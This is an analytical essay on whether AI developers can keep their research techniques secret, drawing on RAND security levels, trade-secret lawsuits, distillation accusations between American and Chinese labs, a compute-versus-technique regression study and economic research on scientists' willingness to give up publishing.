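AI researchers come from a profession that values openness, which makes their techniques harder to keep secret. RAND notes that this openness may make them more willing to answer a stranger who seems professionally curious. Even a company that encrypts every laptop can lose a technique through an employee who enjoys explaining her work. Training employees and limiting who knows a technique would do little to stop someone who believed it belonged to everyone, but these measures can reduce carelessness, which would cause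 most of these leaks.

Aschenbrenner argued that only the state could vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and supply the expertise to resist foreign spies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that governments and developers may have to restrict publication of the riskiest techniques. Their possible legal models include the rules for classified information, export controls on weapons technology and the Invention Secrecy Act, an American law that lets the government keep some patent applications secret. They want an international halt to dangerous AI development rather than the American lead that Aschenbrenner wants, but like him they think that the security of techniques has probably had less attention than the security of weights.

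### What companies already do

In July 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relayed the report, OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek's January release of a rival model allegedly trained with ChatGPT data.

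Under a system OpenAI called "information tenting", employees could access only the projects for which they had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While the company was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. One employee called the secrecy "very tight" and said that "you either had everything or nothing", in an account reposted by the chip-industry site Design & Reuse. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, added fingerprint checks, hired a former security chief from the data company Palantir, and put a retired American general, Paul Nakasone, on its board.

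RAND lists project lists and codenames at level 3, and offline networks and biometric checks at level 4. These measures don't put OpenAI at level 4, because it would also need every measure below that level and the restrictions on private life, which none of these accounts mention. Some of the changes also don't address the event that hastened them, since limiting which employees may talk to each other doesn't prevent distillation.

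In October 2026, a court ordered that a former OpenAI product engineer, who worked outside the research teams, stay in custody. The engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, closely monitoring a few dozen key researchers would not have been enough, because executives also discuss secrets and many other employees can get into the building.

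Internal rules restrain employees much less after they leave, but in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, an employer can often enforce a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a reasonable period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used clauses lasting up to a year for some British staff, and had kept paying at least some of them during that time.

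A year off makes a researcher's knowledge less valuable. At the pace RAND cites, the field improves nearly threefold in a year. If a researcher left with a secret twofold improvement, her new colleagues would have gained more than that by other means before she joined them. Her technique might still add to theirs, but it would no longer give them a lead.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can quit and immediately join a competitor. Employers can give her reasons to stay, such as shares she receives only after several years, but if she leaves, they have to rely on non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law.

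### Trade secrets in court

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees remain free to use their general skill. Protected information is hard to separate from general skill in AI research, where much of the value lies in knowing which experiments are worth running.

Linwei Ding, the engineer whose theft Aschenbrenner cited, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince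 Chhabria overturned the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade secret counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

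Both sides of the debate can use this case. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, yet Ding got around it by simple means, and in Aschenbrenner's view the company caught him only because he was careless afterwards. The indictment came about two years after the thefts began, and by then a technique may have lost much of its value. But someone can take files without passing on the techniques in them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, no rival learned anything from the documents.

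Companies have a harder time in court when a competitor hires their staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over secrets it believed former employees had taken there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of those employees, the engineer Xuechen Li, to misuse xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not let it try again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. Secrets may still have moved between the companies, but the decision means that an employer needs evidence about what its rival knew and did, which it will seldom have.

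Apple also sued OpenAI in 2026, though over a new device rather than AI techniques. According to Calcalist, Apple alleges that OpenAI recruited hundreds of Apple employees and encouraged them to reveal confidential information before they left. Calcalist compares the case to that of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who copied 9.7 gigabytes of files before leaving Google's self-driving car project in 2016. Copying files can leave a record that investigators may find later, but an engineer who remembers that an expensive approach failed can steer her new team away from it without leaving one.

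### Does secrecy slow a laboratory down?

LeCun objected that researchers who work in secret fall behind, a problem that would affect even a company that never leaks. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States should accept some loss of speed because, even if security slowed its research by 10%, it would keep most of its progress as an advantage over China. It would have no such advantage if China stole everything at once.

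That comparison assumes the worst about leaks. A simple calculation, which is not his, gives the general condition. Suppose that a share L of a developer's gains leaks to a rival without restrictions, that the share falls to M with them, and that the restrictions slow the developer's research by a fraction s. Assume also that the rival's own discoveries come at the same pace either way. The developer's lead then grows faster with the restrictions only if

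(1 − s)(1 − M) > 1 − L.

| Share leaking without restrictions (L) | Leakage must fall below this if research slows by 10% | Leakage must fall below this if research slows by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 20% | 11% | Not worthwhile even with no leaks |

If most techniques leak, almost any improvement in security justifies a 10% slowdown. If only a fifth leak, the developer has to stop nearly half of those leaks to make up for the same slowdown, and a 30% slowdown would set the developer back more than perfect secrecy could help. The case for strict security therefore depends on a lot leaking now. Aschenbrenner believed that it was, but RAND's study doesn't estimate how much leaks.

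Nobody has measured the slowdown either. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI's system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it gives no figures. OpenAI still built o1 under these rules, so the rules evidently did not stop it from developing something new. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI's secrecy could hide the basic idea only until o1 appeared, though it might protect the details for longer.

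A company that slows its work to protect its techniques also risks falling behind competitors that don't. With techniques improving threefold a year, if a company worked 10% more slowly than an equally good rival, the rival's methods would be about 26% more efficient after two years. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each company avoids a slowdown that would benefit all of them if they all accepted it. A government could solve the problem by imposing the same rules on everyone. He expected this to happen eventually, and thought companies would suffer less if they tightened security gradually than if they did it all in an emergency. RAND's researchers also advise starting early, because secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up.

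### Would anyone work there?

Defence contractors and trading firms find staff despite strict secrecy rules, so a company at level 3 could probably still recruit good people. Hiring may be harder for AI companies, though. Employees of those other firms knew about the rules when they joined, while many AI researchers started in universities or at companies that published freely, and some reportedly left DeepMind as it restricted publication.

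It would be much harder to persuade researchers to accept Levels 4 and 5. A researcher who can choose between several employers has little reason to pick one that must approve her holidays. Many employees of AI companies also have family, colleagues or citizenship abroad, and Barnett and Scher ask how a developer could achieve good personnel security given these ties. A developer that turned away everyone with foreign connections would lose many talented people, some of whom might join the rivals it feared.

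Aschenbrenner would answer that the strictest rules need to apply only to the few dozen people who know the crucial details. But those people also get the best offers from other employers. He had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. More than a few dozen people may also need to know the details, because RAND's researchers say many techniques have to be shared widely with engineers and support staff before a company can use them.

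If every leading developer had the same secrecy rules, researchers could not escape them by moving to a competitor, though they could still go to a university, an open developer or another country. Many physicists accepted similar rules during the Second World War, but they believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany. Without a comparable emergency, a company would probably have to pay researchers much more, and might still not get the ones it wanted.

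### If AI does more of the research

All these measures are meant to control what people say, take or remember. If AI systems did more of the work, a developer might need to trust fewer people. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to need fewer researchers once AI could improve itself. If he is right, the remaining researchers would have less power to insist on publishing, unless the few AI could not replace became even more valuable.

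The interviewers spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. They asked whether developers would release models that could contribute meaningfully to building the most advanced AI. Of the 20 who addressed this clearly, ten expected developers to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 had the broader expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

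Participants mentioned competitive advantage in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in 10. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case renting it to customers would be a waste. On the other side, participants in 10 interviews mentioned the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A start-up founder thought researchers overrate the chance of secrecy because they forget that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. Three participants doubted that companies could keep an advantage at all, given spying, staff moves and parallel discovery. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the sample was not random, so these numbers are a rough guide to wider opinion.

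Keeping a model internal would help a developer keep its techniques secret, because outsiders can't distill a model or look for clues in its answers if they can't use it. If an AI system devised a technique, tested it and added it to the training code, perhaps only a handful of people would ever understand it, and fewer still would discuss it outside the company.

The company would then depend more heavily on the security of the AI system's weights. Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing a model that could do AI research, since China could use it to produce new techniques indefinitely. Weights are in one way easier to protect than employees' knowledge, because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, but a single theft would do the company far more harm.

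AI systems could also undermine compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to much of a company's code may reveal information to employees who don't have permission to see it. An AI that does research would probably do better work if it could draw on every project, as a human researcher would. The company would then have to choose again between sharing and secrecy, this time for a system that answers questions from hundreds of staff. At level 4, RAND would rule out coding assistants that run on outside computers.

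The transition could be risky too. If a developer replaced many of its researchers with AI, they would leave with recent knowledge of its techniques and might resent the developer, and in California they could join a competitor immediately. More outsiders would know its secrets before the number of insiders who needed to know them had finished falling. Competitors would also be using AI for research, and their systems might find the same techniques without any leak.

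## The case that techniques spread for other reasons

Techniques can spread through job moves, released models, distillation and independent discovery even if no researcher cares about open science. People who explain the spread this way often also claim that whatever a company does manage to hide matters less than its computing power.

If techniques spread because researchers believe in sharing their work, a company could respond by hiring people who care less about publishing, or by letting its staff publish on safer subjects. Neither would help against a rival that hires its researchers away with higher pay or works out the technique independently.

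If techniques spread mainly because researchers want to share them, they should reach everyone at once, with the researchers' names attached, and researchers who change jobs in order to publish should move to more open employers. If techniques mostly spread in other ways, some outsiders should get them long before others, usually with no author's name attached, and techniques should pass between equally secretive companies.

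### People who move for other reasons

In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, top researchers weigh the money, the computing power they would get, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. The article does not list freedom to publish among these factors.

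That list is a journalist's summary rather than a survey, and a researcher who cares a lot about publishing might still ignore it when choosing between two employers that both restrict it. But the researchers' choice of new employers is consistent with the list. Someone who left Google mainly to publish freely would have had little reason to pick OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies were, however, preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make new employees rich.

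Concern about responsible leadership is also an ideal, though different from Merton's. A researcher who fears that powerful AI will fall into the wrong hands may prefer the more secretive company.

Axios notes that researchers who change companies bring tacit knowledge and can attract other scientists. If techniques spread mainly through job moves, a company should start making progress in a new direction soon after it hires someone who has worked on it elsewhere. Techniques should also reach companies that can afford to hire these researchers long before they reach universities and small open developers.

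### What released models teach

A developer that releases a model's weights has to reveal its design, because nobody could run the model otherwise. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) describes parts of K3 as divided into 896 "experts", of which the model uses only 16 at a time. K3 also has a new attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) and a new way of passing information between layers. Moonshot said these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

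Weights alone reveal less about training, but open developers often publish papers as well. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck writes that outsiders can learn a good deal about reinforcement learning from open-weight models. He notes that the models' developers still hide some things, such as their training data mixture, but doubts that this matters much.

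If techniques spread mainly through open releases, most of the ones that spread should come from open developers, and other companies' models should start to resemble the released designs. A closed developer's own techniques would stay inside the company but lose value, because the free alternatives would keep improving.

This route is hard to separate from the wish to share, since a company may release a model because its researchers want it to. If openness starts to cost money, a company that releases models for business reasons will stop, while one that depends on idealistic researchers will have to continue or lose them. Moonshot hasn't faced that choice with K3. 快科技's *K3火了之后Kimi回应质疑* (2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, promised that the company's core techniques and papers would stay public, but also said that an open model could command a proper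 commercial price. Within two days of the launch, Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Since openness was evidently compatible with good business, we can learn little from the release about what Moonshot's researchers would have insisted on.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is a cheap way to transfer much of a large "teacher" model's ability to a smaller "student" model, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Companies routinely distill their own models but object when competitors distill them without permission.

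American developers made several such accusations in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic said the apparently rapid progress of such laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. In September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that it offered no hard evidence of that connection.

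The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment from China's Global Times. After American agencies issued a joint warning in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies used too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point may well be true, but it doesn't show that the accused companies had permission.

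In July, the White House science official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Moonshot's Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original design. His colleague Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

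Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. They don't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February, or a little distillation at the end of training. According to 李, Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Moonshot for releasing the weights but accepted that distillation alone could not have produced K3's performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

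Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Even at 10,000 tokens each, which is a generous guess, they would total 34 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion Huang spoke of training on. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main training run. But Anthropic may not have detected every exchange, and distillation could still matter a great deal afterwards, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen material to teach a model to write code or use tools.

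If distillation is the main reason that followers keep up, they should improve most at whatever the teacher does best, improve soon after each new teacher is released, and fall behind if they lose access. Some of Anthropic's account fits this. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. That suggests MiniMax found the outputs useful, but it doesn't show how much they improved its models.

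A developer that refused to distil would make a good comparison with those accused of it. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted that progress would be slower. But ByteDance also differs from the accused companies in its money, staff and computing power, so any gap between them could have other causes. Nobody has yet measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. The public accusations include numbers of accounts and exchanges, but *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they don't quantify distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask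 how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

Whatever the amount, distillation would work just as well against a company whose researchers were all perfectly discreet.

### The same idea twice

AI researchers read the same papers, buy similar chips and run into the same problems, so they often try the same solutions. If techniques spread mainly through independent discovery, several laboratories should find a technique at about the same time, including some that have had no contact with each other. Their versions should also differ in details that copying would have preserved. In that case, secrecy would do little to slow rivals down, even at RAND's fifth security level.

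The Chinchilla result looks like an example of independent discovery. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. All three companies could build on the scaling paper that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so two of the three discoveries may have had a common origin. Researchers at all three companies could also have heard rumours.

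However, Buck also cites OpenAI, which was secretive about the training method behind o1. He has heard that the company wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method, which suggests that inventors can overestimate how obvious their ideas are.

A rival can also reach the same performance by a different method. Huang said that Moonshot's new procedure for adjusting the weights got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as earlier methods got out of 40 trillion. If he is right, Moonshot caught up partly through its own inventions, and American companies could not have prevented that by keeping all their techniques secret.

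In practice, a technique can spread through a leak and independent discovery together. A laboratory may learn from a new employee or a rival's product only that an approach works, and then have to work out how for itself. It would be difficult to say afterwards how much each contributed.

### How much compute explains

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how much techniques matter. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's known or estimated training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

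They then fitted an equation to the data:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, adjusted for lucky guesses. The logarithm of compute is to base 10, so b is the gain from ten times as much compute. The period effect measures the progress that all developers have shared since the first year of the data. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models score than those of small developers with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

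The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. We can convert the other effects into compute by dividing them by b. The effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to reach the same score.

Compute grew far more than that. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. By the study's figures, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 89%. Shared progress alone would have raised it to 47%, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects alone would have raised it to 37%. GPT-4.5 scored below 89% because it used its compute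 less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Techniques mattered more for small models. A Google model was the first in the data to reach 15% on the test. Nvidia later passed that score with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the reduction. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects explain 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, an efficient model could get 41 times as much out of its compute as an inefficient one.

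### What a developer effect contains

The study's title asks about "secret sauce", and its largest developer effects are enormous. The factors below follow from its coefficients.

| Developer | Estimated efficiency compared with small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
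| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | No |

A developer effect includes everything that makes a company's models consistently better for their compute, such as good data, skilled engineers and teacher models, not just secret techniques. The study calculates compute from a model's own size and training text, so when a company distils a large model into a small one, the compute used to train the large one isn't counted. The small model then looks very efficient, even if the company used a well-known method. A company's models would also look efficient if test questions got into their training data.

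The ranking itself is a reason for caution. Most of the data come from a leaderboard for open-weight models, and the largest effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft rather than to the companies best known for hiding their methods. Companies that specialise in small models may also get the largest effects, though this pattern is not statistically significant.

The estimates for closed developers are very uncertain. The study's margin of error, taken at face value, means OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as small developers to more than 500 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates for 16 large models whose makers don't disclose their size. When they left those models out, compute still contributed most at the frontier, but that result can't be used to judge how good the closed developers' secrets are.

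A real secret may not show up as a developer effect. If a company invents something halfway through the period, part of the benefit goes into the remainder for its later models. If the technique then spreads to everyone, the benefit counts as shared progress.

### Does compute make secrets unimportant?

The 80–90% figure describes how the best models improved over about two years, while compute grew 5,000-fold. Companies competing at the same time differ much less in compute. Because the equation measures compute in multiples, a technique worth ten times as much compute would close about three-quarters of the twentyfold gap that Liang described. If two companies had equally large data centres, techniques and data could determine which had the better model.

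Compute and techniques are also harder to separate in practice than in the equation. Huang said that Moonshot's new way of passing information between layers allowed a model as large as K3 to train stably. A company without such a technique might be unable to use more chips, yet the study would credit compute for the improvement the technique made possible. Distillation also makes the two hard to separate, because the student model benefits from compute that the teacher's owner paid for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, presents distillation partly as a response to China's shortage of chips.

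The choice of test also matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes a long-run catching up that is guaranteed only on measures with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One wants reliable help with short tasks, and a cheap model will eventually be good enough for her. The other wants a model to work alone for as long as possible, so he will keep noticing the difference between a cheap model and a better one. How large a secret technique's benefit appears also depends on the measure. In the study's equation, a tenfold technique raises a score of 90% only to about 95%, but it halves the number of mistakes.

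The data also stop in March 2025, so they miss anything companies have invented since. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. These models use extra compute while they answer, which the data did not record. When Mertens and colleagues included them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning was one of the most important techniques that a company had recently tried to hide, so the study is weakest on the kind of secret most relevant to this dispute.

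The study gives some support to both sides. It suggests that no company or country can stay ahead for long through better techniques alone, so a leaked technique is less damaging than Aschenbrenner feared. But it also takes the developer effects as a sign that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. It adds that if companies can't keep increasing compute so quickly, further progress will have to come more from techniques, which would make secrets more valuable.

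### What insiders know

Buck tried to estimate the value of secrets by asking how far into the future an outsider would have to see to be as well informed as someone working at a leading AI company. His answer was about two and a half months, close to the median guess of the company employees he had asked. He thinks that techniques are the least important part of what insiders know, and that the companies have few large technical secrets. As evidence, he points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite being developed with less compute and worse data.

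His estimate probably understates what a competitor would learn. He was asking which information helps to make AI safe, so he set aside details of model design and training, which he thinks seldom affect safety but which a competitor would want. He is also unusually well connected. Company employees talk to him regularly, and a few have told him what seemed to be important commercial secrets, so someone without his contacts would be further behind. One reader commented under the post that insiders can also run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading about other people's.

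The best objection came from another reader, who believed that companies had kept many trade secrets but could not reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models. The reader suggested that distillation might be contributing more than Buck implied, that the open models might be worse than they looked, or that the secrets might not matter much.

Buck partly accepts the first explanation. In a footnote, he says that open-weight developers probably distilled a lot, so their techniques are further behind than their models' performance suggests. If so, open developers could fall further behind once closed companies learned to block distillation, which would mean the secrets had been valuable.

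A third reader defended the second explanation, arguing that open developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and take less care to keep test questions out of their training data. Zvi's sceptical commentary *On Kimi K3* adds that many people badly want to believe that Chinese open models are catching up. But K3 also did well with ordinary users. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text and beat the standard version of an Anthropic model that had been at the frontier weeks earlier. Leaked test questions can't easily explain these results, although people may prefer an answer for its style.

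Buck thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train their models to behave well. One reader found this surprising, because such methods have less commercial value than others and researchers have a stronger moral reason to publish them. If researchers' wish to share were enough to overcome secrecy, these techniques should be among the first to spread. Another reader disputed the example, saying that the companies had already published quite a lot about these methods.

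The reader who believed in well-kept secrets also had the impression that much more information flows between the leading companies than from them to open developers. This is only one person's impression, but it is what one would expect if techniques spread mainly through job moves and private conversations. If researchers spread techniques because they believed in open science, open developers should have received them just as soon as other leading companies did.

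## What researchers give up in order to publish

The argument that secrecy will fail depends on researchers wanting to publish badly enough for their employers to notice. Salaries are a better test of this than asking researchers, since few scientists will say that they don't care about science. If a scientist chooses a job that lets her publish over a similar one that pays more but doesn't, publishing is worth at least the difference in pay to her. Economists use the term "taste for science" for a willingness to give up pay for the freedom to publish and to choose one's own problems.

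### Several offers to the same scientist

Comparing scientists' pay at open and secretive companies understates how much they give up to publish, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one scientist could earn $100,000 at a secretive company or $80,000 at an open one, and a more talented scientist could earn $125,000 or $100,000. Each would give up a fifth of her pay to publish. But if the first takes the secretive job and the second takes the open one, both earn $100,000, so comparing their salaries would show no pay cut for publishing.

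In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, for a total of 164. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the scientist could continue her current research.

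*Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015), summarizes his results. Across the whole group, open jobs seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. But when he compared offers made to the same person, the open jobs paid less. Williams puts the discount at about 20%, although the coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary works out at 17%. The result was similar when he left out university jobs.

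Stern's model of how employers set pay can be written like this:

pay = ability × [base + S × (f × b − a)]

An employer that takes part in open science gets more value from a scientist's work, and the scientist bargains for a share of that gain. She also values the openness itself, so the open job pays less whenever openness is worth more to her than her share of the gain. If openness is worth 30% of base pay to her and her share is worth 10%, the open job will pay 20% less. The discount may therefore understate how much she values openness.

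It may also overstate how much she values science. Williams points out that these biologists could have accepted lower pay to build a publication record and get a better job later, in which case part of the discount was an investment. Stern also found that jobs with good colleagues and a free choice of projects paid less, and a closed developer can offer both without letting anyone publish.

Even at face value, a 20% discount isn't much of an obstacle for a rich company. If an open employer pays 80% of what a closed one pays, the closed one pays 25% more. For 100 researchers who would each earn $1 million at an open employer, the extra pay comes to $25 million a year. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. One year of that package would cover the extra pay for all 100 for two and a half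 years.

Whether the extra pay is worthwhile depends on how close the research is to a product. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, in which scientists accept lower pay in return for control over their work. Their example is a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project's expected value is about $10 million at the beginning and $5 billion just before the last stage. Saving on scientists' pay therefore matters a good deal at the beginning and hardly at all by the last stage. By the same logic, an AI company about to launch a model can afford to pay its researchers to stay silent, while one doing research that may take twenty years to pay off will find it harder. This fits LeCun's view that openness matters most in basic research.

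### Scientists who would stop publishing for nothing

Stern's discount is an average, and scientists differ a lot in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

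Sauermann and Roach had earlier asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing (*The Price of Silence*). Some respondents seemed to regard writing papers as a burden. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) reports that those who wanted careers in industry cared particularly little about publishing, so a company that wants its staff to publish may have to pay them extra to do it.

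A closed developer doesn't have to satisfy the average scientist. If 35 out of 100 suitable candidates would give up publishing without extra pay, a company that needs 30 people can hire them all from that group. It has a problem only if it needs more than 35 people, or needs particular people among the other 65.

Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who considered themselves very able, and those who had trained at top universities, asked for more money than others to give up publishing. They concluded that firms were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. This is the best evidence from economics that secrecy drives away good researchers. But these scientists also expected higher pay in jobs that allowed publication, so they would be expensive to hire either way.

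These were students answering hypothetical questions, and most of them had never turned down a large salary. They also wanted to publish for different reasons, some to gain recognition from their peers, some to contribute to society, and some to move to a better-paid job. An employer can satisfy the last group with money. Patents may satisfy those who want recognition, since Sauermann and Roach think they increasingly earn scientists respect. Neither money nor patents would do much to satisfy someone who believes that results should be open.

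### What publishing does for an AI researcher

Publishing papers helps AI researchers get jobs in industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its referees' scores even for rejected papers, so the economists could compare accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had scored about as well. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

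So a young researcher has a good reason to publish even if she doesn't care about open science and hopes to work somewhere secretive. Once she has the job, she may not need the papers any more. Five years after moving, researchers who had joined the six companies were publishing 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs, and 46% fewer papers on AI. But they produced more highly cited AI papers, so they hadn't stopped sharing important work.

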